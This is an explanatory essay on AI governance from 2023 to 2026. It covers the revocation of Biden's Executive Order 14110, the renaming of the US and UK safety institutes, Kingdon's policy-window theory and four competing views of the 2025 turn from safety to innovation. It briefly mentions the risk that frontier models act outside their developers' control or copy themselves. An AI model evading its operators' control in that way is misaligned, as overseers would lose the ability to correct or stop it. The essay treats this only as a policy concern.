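# AI governance proposals after the 2025 turn from safety to innovation

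## What was proposed by 2024 and how governments changed course

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, company promises and international agreements through which governments try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. From 2023 onwards, much of this work focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Officials and researchers feared that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might act outside its developers' control, and that governments would find out only after its release. By the end of 2024 they had put forward proposals for detecting such dangers earlier. In 2025 several of the governments behind those proposals shifted their focus from AI safety to speeding up AI development and adoption.

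### The proposals at the end of 2024

Most of the American proposals depended on Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In it, Biden directed the Department of Commerce to make companies report on very large training runs, initially those whose training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) exceeded 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put those reports on a regular schedule, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

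Pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before users get it, was voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), an office inside the federal standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested models on similar terms. Both institutes were set up in November 2023. They were the clearest example of a proposal that governments had already given staff and budgets, though neither could order a company to do anything.

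Licensing, which would require developers to get a government's permission to build or release a frontier model, was the most far-reaching proposal and had the least support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for one that September. Congress had not passed a licensing law by the end of 2024.

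International efforts centered on a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that, before the next summit in Paris, they would publish frameworks identifying the risks they would treat as intolerable. In September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In November, a group of governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others supported a stronger proposal, an agency with inspection powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no governments founded one.

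The European Union, by contrast, had passed a statute, the AI Act. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models were due to apply a year later. The EU would need to legislate again to undo the Act, whereas an American president could quickly drop his predecessor's programme.

### The chronology of 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. He did so in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and actions. Trump justified the revocations as a whole by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI.

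Trump gave the reason three days later, on 23 January, when he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation, made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

On 10 and 11 February 2025, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and adoption than to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement.

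On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute, which let it keep its initials.

On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 23 July, a day after the 180 days ended, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The plan was mostly about building faster and removing regulation, but it also included security measures on chip exports and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

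In December the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The same month, Trump turned his attention to the American states with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he called Order 14110 "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry."

In that December text, Trump wrote that he had revoked Biden's order "pursuant to" Order 14179. He had in fact revoked it in Order 14148, as he correctly wrote in a letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March 2025. He used Order 14148 to end Biden's instructions and Order 14179 to tell agencies what to do about everything those instructions had already produced.

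### What revoking an executive order does

An executive order has the force of law if the president can trace it to a power in the Constitution or a statute. It does not expire when its author leaves office, but Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service introduction, that a later president can normally revoke it at once and without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the requirement in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump's list of 20 January likewise includes a 2021 order in which Biden had revoked several of Trump's own orders on federal regulation.

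Congress can break the cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute. It did so with several sanctions on Russia, which a president can now lift only through the procedure in the statute. Congress never did this for the reporting and testing provisions of Order 14110, so the president could revoke them by order on 20 January.

How quickly a new president can reverse what agencies did under an earlier order depends on the form of the action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016), a note written as Trump prepared for his first term. The Federation of American Scientists' digest of that note, *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, explains that a new president can immediately revoke orders and direct agencies to withdraw guidance. Finished regulations take longer because an agency has to follow set procedures to repeal them. The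 law firm K&L Gates adds, in *Rollbacks and Repeals* (2024), that an agency generally needs no public notice or comment period to drop guidance that lacked the force of law. Another firm, Venable (2016), notes that a president cannot cancel an agency's final action by executive order, and that the action stays in force until the agency revokes or amends it.

Applied to Order 14110, these rules give quite different results for different parts of Biden's programme.

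Instructions that agencies had not yet carried out ended on 20 January. The reporting duty on companies also lost its basis, because it came from Biden's instruction to the Department of Commerce. The Defense Production Act, the statute Biden had relied on, remained law, and a later president could use it again.

The pending rule on regular reports was only a proposal, so it bound nobody and there was nothing to repeal. Revoking the order did not withdraw the proposal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could still have continued with it if the bureau's leaders had wanted to and could point to authority in a statute. But they were no longer under orders to do so, and the new president had the opposite policy. If the bureau had finished the rule in the last months of Biden's term, the new administration would have had to repeal it formally or rely on Congress to overturn it under the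 Congressional Review Act, which lets legislators strike down recent regulations.

Guidance already issued stayed in force until somebody withdrew it. The best evidence is Trump's Order 14179, which gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 60 days to revise two memoranda from 2024: M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. The revisions would have been unnecessary if the memoranda had lapsed along with Biden's order. The office issued replacements on 3 April, about ten days late.

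Finished reports and technical documents also remained. An administration can take a report off a website or tell agencies to ignore it, but anyone who wanted the evaluation methods and risk guidance NIST had published by then already had them. US AISI survived because the Department of Commerce had created it and Order 14110 contained no clause founding it.

Biden's Order 14110 had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump's revocation removed that amendment but left the emergency in place. He reported the revocation to Congress, as the statutes on emergencies required, and wrote in the same letter that the cyber emergency "remains in effect."

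Trump ordered reviews of what remained after 20 January. In Order 14148 he had the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked orders. He also ordered a review of national security memoranda from the Biden years, including one from October 2024 that gave US AISI a part in testing models for security risks. Order 14179 set up a further review, for AI alone, under the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. If agencies could not suspend or rescind a measure at once, Trump told them to grant "all available exemptions" until they could, so a rule could stop having effect well before an agency repealed it. There was precedent for undoing measures taken under revoked orders. Richards notes that when Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on regulation in 2009, he told agencies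 to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them.

Reviewers had to look for actions that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. The policy was AI dominance "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security." An official who wanted to keep a Biden-era programme could therefore defend it by showing that it served security or competitiveness. The text does not prove that anyone reasoned this way, but it gave officials room to defend some of the old measures on grounds other than "safety".

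### Kingdon's policy windows

The legal rules explain why Biden's programme was undone so quickly, but not why a government takes up a proposal or might return to one it has dropped. The usual starting point for that question is the work of John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why some subjects reach a decision while others, no less deserving, never do.

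In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described three streams that run side by side and mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because a statistic changes or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and recombine proposals, sometimes for years before any politician asks for one. A proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values and seems likely to withstand objections to its cost and politics. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

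A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A change in the problem stream or the political stream, such as a crash or a new president, usually opens it. The streams must then be joined by what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, advocates who put their time and reputation into an idea and have it ready when the moment comes. In a survey of later research, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often brief chance to join the streams, and they stress that Kingdon's theory is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI policy is such a situation, because one official may see a powerful model as a hazard to the public while a colleague sees it as an asset that China wants to copy.

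Kingdon's own cases include the health maintenance organisation, or HMO, which provides members' medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. Prepaid group practices such as Kaiser-Permanente had worked this way for decades. Brown's *Competition and Health Cost Containment* describes how the idea reached the Nixon administration. By 1970 the administration had to do something about rising medical costs, but it did not want extensive regulation, higher charges for patients or national health insurance. Advocates persuaded it that HMOs were a market solution. Within the year it had asked Congress for an HMO option in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for the elderly, and in 1971 it began to spend discretionary money on planning about a hundred HMOs. Congress passed an HMO statute in 1973.

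All three streams are present here. Costs were the problem, prepaid practice was the proposal, and the politics came from a Republican president who needed a health policy that was not regulation. The episode is also a case of reframing, which means giving a proposal a new justification, whether or not its content changes. Some reformers had long supported prepaid practice, and it gained a conservative sponsor under a new name and with an argument about markets. Its content also changed somewhat, since the administration applied the model to looser and more varied kinds of organisation than the original group practices. Telling whether a renamed measure has really changed requires comparing the two versions.

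The theory also depends on timing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so advocates have to prepare solutions in advance. Even then, most windows close before anyone uses them. Getting a subject discussed is also far from getting a measure adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when a government selects one of several competing ideas and formally makes it policy. By that standard, the summits of 2023 and 2024 had done much to put AI governance on the agenda but had produced little policy.

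The theory's weakness is that it is easy to say afterwards that a window was open because the proposal passed, or shut because it failed, and such an explanation could never be wrong. The claim that most windows go unused helps, since it implies that one can identify a window before knowing whether a proposal will pass. To use the theory honestly, one needs separate evidence for each stream: an incident or finding that officials were treating as a problem, a text that was ready to adopt, and a politician with a reason to act.

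### Four questions and five outcomes

Names are poor evidence of what happened to a proposal. An office can drop the word "safety" from its name and still run the same tests, and lawmakers can remove every duty from a bill without changing its title. The answers to four questions are better evidence.

Proposals can be compared on four points. The first is who sponsors them. A sponsor is a government, agency, legislator or international body that commits its authority, money or votes to a proposal. An endorsement from a company or a think tank does not count. The second is whether a company or state that ignores the proposal faces a legal consequence. The third is which risks it covers. A testing programme limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons is narrower than one that also covers loss of control or discrimination. The fourth is who sees the results, because legislators and the public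 cannot act on a report that goes in confidence to one agency, however good it is.

At the end of 2024 the answers stood roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Does it bind? | Risks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | US Department of Commerce, under Order 14110 | Yes, by order; rule on regular reports pending | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | The department, in confidence |
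| Pre-release testing | US AISI and UK AISI | No | Mainly biology, cyber and autonomous action | Developer and institutes; some summaries public |
| Licensing | Two US senators | It would, if enacted | Broad | The licensing body |
| Safety institutes | American and British governments | No power over companies | Broad, with a focus on frontier models | Institutes, partly the public |
| Summit commitments | Host and signatory governments | No | Severe risks from frontier models | The public, where companies publish |
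| UN panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | No | Broad | Member states and the public |

Five things could happen to a proposal next. It is stranded when it has lost its sponsor and found no other that can carry it out. A senator who reintroduces a bill every year without bringing it any nearer to a vote does not count as such a sponsor. A proposal is renamed when the same sponsor continues substantially the same work under another title. It is narrowed when the sponsor keeps it but cuts something substantial, such as the list of risks, the number of companies covered or the group of people who see the findings. It is rebuilt elsewhere when a different legislature, agency or country adopts much the same measure, as a state might after the federal government drops one. It has returned when the government that dropped it takes it up again.

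These outcomes can overlap or follow one another. An office may be both renamed and narrowed, and a proposal stranded in the spring of 2025 may have returned by the autumn of 2026. A return may also be partial. For example, a government may revive a test it had abandoned but make it voluntary instead of compulsory, as first planned, or no longer publish the results.

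## Four views of what the change did

Observers of the events of 2025 disagree about which of these outcomes was most common. Some think governments corrected a mistake, others think they mostly changed their words, and others think they gave up something essential. A fourth possibility is that there was never much to give up.

Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the American institute still runs the same tests. The rest is about what was worth keeping. Knowing which tests the institute runs won't resolve that, because people who agree that a proposal was dropped in 2025 can still disagree about whether it should have been.

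### Governments corrected a mistake

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known case for the turn at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he thought the response at such conferences was often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse."

Vance expected AI to transform medicine, defence and employment, and thought heavy regulation could kill the industry while it was still young. He also said that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (Nextgov, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025). The reasoning is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lawyers and a testing department, while a start-up with ten employees cannot. A large company may therefore welcome rules that keep small rivals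 out. Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it is "for the benefit of our people or for the benefit of the incumbent" (reprinted by eTrade for all). He could have pointed to OpenAI, which had the best-known product on the market when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had a different complaint when he renamed US AISI in June. He said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that "censorship and regulations" had for far too long been used "under the guise of national security." In a speech that day, he said he wanted the new centre to be somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards," according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

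The charge of censorship is odd, because the office accused of it tested models for dangerous capabilities. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces the charge to a suspicion among some Republicans that people who talk about "AI safety" are really promoting a left-wing social agenda. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender." Kraus opposes the turn but grants that the suspicion had some basis, because people sometimes used "safety" for work on misinformation, diversity and climate change.

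Competition with China was another argument for the change. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a post from 27 January 2025 by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Sacks concluded that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Cruz likewise said that America would win by out-innovating China, not by adopting "European-style regulations."

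Free-market institutes and business groups developed these remarks into a fuller argument. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and warned that if regulation crippled Western technology companies, autocratic governments would fill the gap. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the Paris speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift." Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, argued in testimony to a House committee that consumers would not be left unprotected, because courts and agencies can already deal with harms from AI under laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, product defects and product recalls. He wanted Congress to temporarily stop states from adding more AI rules so that the market could grow.

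Kraus gives a more technical argument for waiting. Lawmakers who require one round of tests for every model above a compute threshold are assuming that training ends before use begins. If future systems keep improving while people use them, the model in service a year later will differ from the one that passed the test. Regulators who wait may therefore write better rules.

But most of the laws Thierer lists provide a remedy after somebody has been harmed. The reporting and testing proposals of 2023 were meant to let a government find out about a dangerous model before its release, and a lawsuit is a poor substitute for that if the harm is an epidemic. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) quotes Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, who saw no reason to exempt AI from expectations that are normal in other industries.

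The argument about incumbents is strong against licensing, since a licence can protect those who already hold one, but weak against the reporting duty, which applied only to the very largest training runs and so did not affect start-ups. By March 2025, the incumbents were asking for less regulation. Abiri quotes Google's complaint to the White House that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Google also asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, a request that Vance would have had to treat with suspicion under his own test.

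Sacks was also wrong about China, or at least hasty. Abiri notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. Much of the Chinese regime concerns political content, so it is a poor model for testing whether an AI system can help build a weapon. But the rules do slow Chinese companies down, and those companies remained competitive.

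Secretary Lutnick's complaint applies least to US AISI, because the office had never been able to limit anyone. The day after the renaming, Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick had promised both that national security standards would apply and that they would not limit innovators.

Some people who found the earlier summits too speculative did not want deregulation. The article on eTrade for all praises the Paris summit for moving from long-term risks to jobs, market concentration and the public good, and for giving the United Nations a larger role. It suggests that the United States may have refused to sign the closing statement because it was too "leftist" for the Trump administration.

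### Governments mostly changed their words

On the day Lutnick renamed the institute, Brad Carson described the decision as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and as a sign of support from both parties. Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI policy in the public interest. His comments appeared in the group's announcement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

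Commerce Secretary Lutnick's plans for CAISI gave good grounds for thinking that the office's role had changed little. He wanted it to evaluate models, look for vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems, and serve as the main government contact for companies that wanted testing. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). These were already among the main subjects of pre-release testing under Biden. A FedScoop reporter concluded that the office's primary role "appears to be more or less the same."

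Americans for Responsible Innovation added that NIST's evaluation work began in Trump's first term and that the White House's budget outline maintained funding for AI research. The history matters politically because officials have less reason to end a programme they see as their own than one they see as Biden's.

A good argument for preferring the new version to the old is that it might last longer. Biden's order covered many risks but had only one party's support, and it lasted fifteen months. A testing programme that covers only weapons and hacking, but that both Republicans and Democrats want, might survive several changes of president. Officials can want to know whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make nerve gas without sharing the fears of the Bletchley delegates. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy and welcomed the turn, told CyberScoop that protections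 could keep a place in the administration's plans if they served national security and competitiveness. She gave the example of cybersecurity that stops the theft of intellectual property.

Britain's conduct in Paris fits this account too. Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing the statement, although their refusals looked like a joint rejection of safety. A British spokesman said the text did not adequately address "broader questions around national security" (Newsday, 2025). Britain wanted the text to say more about at least one kind of danger, and three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Courtney Lang of the technology trade group ITI pointed out in *Lawfare Daily* that the American administration was three weeks old and had not yet worked out its own AI policy (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025).

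Carvao gave the best-known reply on 3 July, a month after the renaming, by which time he had become more critical. "Language is never neutral," he wrote. In his view, the new name marked a move from a vision of AI governance built on long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first.

A new name proves little by itself, but some details support Carvao's argument. Kraus notes that UK AISI said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 Britain had promised to study bias and misinformation. Unlike US AISI, CAISI has the task of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." This puts its staff in an awkward position, because if they find a serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator may use the finding to justify the kind of rule the staff are supposed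 to resist.

Lutnick's list of risks does not mention loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. He introduced the list with "such as", so the omission alone proves nothing. Elazari's remark that security protections had to be "instrumental" to competitiveness is more worrying for anyone who relies on continuity, because it implies that the protections are safe only as long as they help competitiveness. Even Carson said that Congress still had to give CAISI enough "resources and authority." His verdict was a forecast based on a press release, and it can be checked only against the tests that the renamed offices later ran.

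### Governments gave up something essential

Kraus has compiled the broadest list of losses. He begins with the G7, whose members agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code covered tests for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. In June 2025 the G7 issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". It discusses the strain on power grids and the risk of countries and firms missing out on the technology, but omits biological threats and deepfake fraud.

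Kraus finds the same pattern elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit the use of AI for disrupting elections. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody replaced it at the next conference. NATO published a plan in 2025 to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that "some acquisition and procedural risks" came with speed. In the United States, Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing a federal law in their place. Kraus acknowledges that some efforts survived, including new state laws, joint testing by several safety institutes, technical standards and plans for a UN scientific panel, but he regards these as "increasingly the exception rather than the norm."

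Kraus's examples involve two kinds of loss. The first is in the range of subjects covered. A government might reasonably worry about deepfakes in elections, biased decisions, mass unemployment and people's attachment to AI companions, but none of these fits easily into an office for cyber, biological and chemical threats. The second is lost time. Nuclear technology has the International Atomic Energy Agency and particle physics has CERN, but AI has no comparable institution, and no one yet has a reliable way to check whether a country is keeping a promise about AI. Kraus expects that developing the institution and the means of checking will take years, and he fears that governments will start only when a crisis has left them weeks to do it.

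Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, attended Vance's speech. She told Frazier and colleagues that American silence on AI governance left a "scary vacuum". She noted that at a state dinner the night before the speech, China's vice premier had talked about ethical AI and responsible deployment, much as American officials used to. In her account, the United States stopped promoting common rules and also left the subject to a rival.

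### The argument that deregulation harms security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the most systematic case against the turn. He accepts his opponents' aim of national security and argues that deregulation defeats it. His argument does not require them to care about bias or public accountability.

Abiri criticizes a line of reasoning he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this reasoning, every month gained in building frontier AI adds more to a country's security than any near-term reduction in risk from oversight, so a government should delay or dilute its rules until it has a lead that nobody can close. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

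He starts with how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and drew $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

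Abiri gives several reasons why rivals catch up. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Developers openly released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023. Researchers take what they know to new employers. Chip controls pushed Chinese engineers to work more efficiently, and DeepSeek reportedly trained its model for about $6 million, although Abiri concedes that the full cost of development was probably much higher. These figures suggest that a country that gives up oversight to get ahead gains a lead of months.

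Abiri next asks how burdensome rules really are. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, in a "sandbox", authorisation took 40% less time than usual and participating firms raised 15% more money. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set it deadlines. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. As a counterexample, Abiri cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He concludes that how a rule is designed matters more than whether there is one.

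That leaves security itself, which he examines over three periods taken from Senate testimony that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in 2023.

- Over about a year, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. The usual remedies for disinformation are labels that record where an image came from, duties on platforms to disclose how they rank content, and liability for foreseeable harm. Each depends on regulation, because a company that adopts them alone bears the cost while its competitors do not.
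- Over one to three years, AI may help more people make biological weapons. Governments could respond with audits of powerful models, screening of DNA orders and extra scrutiny above compute thresholds, but companies will find ways round a threshold that nobody enforces. Nor can anyone recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.
- Beyond three years, a system might match or exceed people at planning and strategy. Developers who are racing have less time to find out whether it does what they intend, and a rival who steals the weights gets the capability without the safeguards. A government might even act on a false rumour that its rival is about to succeed.

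The article's title comes from the last step of its argument. If China reasons the same way as the United States, each country drops its safeguards because it expects the other to, and both face dangers that neither can contain. Abiri thinks the same fear keeps international agreements weak, since each government suspects that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival.

Abiri's figures on the American lead support his argument less than they appear to. Biden's order was in force for almost all of the period when the gap closed, and Sacks concluded from the same Chinese progress that the order had held American firms back. The timing probably doesn't give either man much support, since the order required so little of companies. MMLU is also a poor measure of a gap once all the strong models score near the top, and the data stop in early 2025. Abiri says that a lead of a year could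 justify the sacrifice if it were decisive, so showing that leads are short does not settle the question.

The evidence on the burden of regulation comes mostly from other industries, and much of it compares one kind of regulation with another. Drug reviews became faster, but that does not show how fast an unregulated industry would have moved. Abiri cites Baidu's six-month wait to show that China does regulate AI. He then argues that oversight need not cause delay, because most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Both accounts may be true of different years, but six months is still a substantial delay for a developer.

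The part about security is stronger, but it depends on whether AI regulation is more like disarmament or a fire code. A country that disarms alone only weakens itself, and if regulation works that way, Washington was right to wait for Beijing. A fire code, however, benefits the country that adopts it whatever the neighbours do. Abiri's slogan echoes nuclear deterrence and so suggests disarmament, but his best examples are closer to fire codes. Americans would be safer from fake videos of their candidates if American platforms had to label them, even if China did nothing. The nuclear comparison fits theft and racing at the frontier better, and Abiri agrees that no country can solve those problems alone.

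However, few officials have defended the Regulation Sacrifice in its pure form. The White House kept chip controls and DNA screening in its 2025 plan, and Anthropic, while calling for American dominance, asked that the government be able to assess any powerful model quickly. Kraus grants that a lighter touch could speed up progress in health care and road safety and help democracies keep up with China. A defender of the turn can add that most of the losses Kraus lists were speeches, pledges and draft laws.

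### There was little to lose

No prominent figure in the debate seems to have taken this position, so it is better treated as an alternative explanation. Its premises come largely from people who hold other views.

The only real duty Executive Order 14110 placed on developers of frontier models was to report large training runs. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, and lawyers disputed whether the act authorized it. When he left office, the rule on regular reports was unfinished, neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, and Congress had not voted on licensing.

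International measures were weaker still. Abiri, who deplores the turn, writes that the governments at Bletchley made only one binding commitment, to meet again, and that the G7's reports were voluntary so that no country would hold back its own industry. In Paris, the signatories only "noted" the companies' safety commitments, which eTrade for all describes as just short of ignoring them. Kraus counts the Munich pledge on elections among the losses, but it expired under its own terms three weeks before Trump took office.

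One view is that the turn mostly showed how little governments had done. On this view, it is fairer to compare 2025 with what was likely to happen without the turn than with everything that had been proposed. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election and kept Biden's order, the government would have continued to receive confidential reports from a handful of companies, and the institutes would have continued to test whatever those companies chose to share. Licensing would still have needed a majority in Congress, which it had never come close to having.

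The best reply to those who count only legal duties is that binding law often starts as non-binding commitments. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, as saying that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to the White House. Within months, promises from American firms had become the common position of seven governments, and a legislature could have drawn on that position for the terms of a statute. Institutes also accumulate staff, methods and working relationships with developers, which a later government cannot create quickly.

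The example is limited because the code that grew out of voluntary promises was also voluntary. But it shows that the disagreement depends on how often nonbinding measures become law. Governments gave up very little in 2025 if such measures usually stay nonbinding, but the loss could be large if some were on their way to becoming law, and it would become clear only later, when those laws had not been passed.

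### Where the views part

The four accounts lead to different expectations about what happened after 2025.

| | A mistake corrected | Mostly new words | Something essential lost | Little to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did duties find successors? | Few are needed, since older laws cover the harms | Testing by agreement does most of the work | Other governments fill the gap only in part | New statutes are the first real duties, not replacements |
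| Did the institutes' work change? | It moves towards standards that companies want | The main tests continue | It covers fewer risks and the public sees less | The institutes lack power before and after |
| Did cooperation outlive American support? | It lasts where it helps trade and adoption | Technical work continues quietly | It shrinks, or drops safety | Meetings continue because they never bound anyone |
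| Did reframing keep a proposal's purpose? | The old purpose was the problem | Yes, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Only while the purpose also serves competition | There was a purpose but hardly any law |
| What caused the outcomes? | Governments saw that rules cost too much | Both parties wanted security | Trump, lobbying and the race with China | Proposals had a weak legal form |

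The reporting requirement offers the clearest comparison of duties because it did bind companies. A true successor would give some government the same information and penalise developers who withheld it. Those who call the turn a correction must also hold that older laws are enough to deal with harm. A serious incident would be strong evidence against their view if officials learned of it too late and earlier reports or tests would have revealed it.

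Judging whether the institutes' work changed requires comparing, before and after the renaming, the risks they tested for, the companies that gave them access and the findings they published. If CAISI ran as many tests as US AISI but published less about them, Carson would be right about the mission and Carvao about accountability.

Cooperation is harder to judge, since meetings can go on for years without achieving anything. Joint tests, shared methods and agreed findings are better evidence of it than communiqués. The loss was smaller than Givens feared if other governments continued this work after the US government lost interest. If they dropped it even where American officials had no objection, the cause was probably domestic.

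The reframing view is easiest to judge in cases where safety and competition conflict, such as a test that might delay an American company's release or a chip rule that costs an American manufacturer sales. A measure that survives in such cases has kept some of its substance as well as its name. When an American office finds that a Chinese model is insecure, the finding serves both aims, so it cannot show which one the office cares about.

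People on the same side disagree about causes. Abiri blames companies that want to avoid accountability and politicians who like simple stories. Kraus holds Trump responsible for much of the change but not all of it. France, which had a young AI company, Mistral, to protect, joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. There is also a little evidence of an earlier shift among executives, though not enough to show that they influenced any government. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by leading AI figures from 2017 to 2025 and found that their faith in technology as the answer to social problems generally grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though their views also became more divided.

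The proposals that survived offer a rough way to tell these explanations apart. If American pressure was decisive, governments that could resist it should have kept their rules. If competition with China was decisive, measures that hamper China should have done better than measures that hamper domestic firms, whoever was in office. If legal form was decisive, statutes should have outlasted orders and pledges, even in countries whose leaders had lost enthusiasm for them.

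## Reporting large training runs to government

Biden's reporting duty was the only American proposal in place at the end of 2024 that could put a company in legal trouble for ignoring it. The federal government dropped the duty in January 2025 and has since asked developers only to share information voluntarily. California and New York have passed laws that use the same threshold of 10^26 operations and carry fines, but neither law requires a developer to tell any government that it is about to train a model.

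### What Biden ordered companies to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from developers building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

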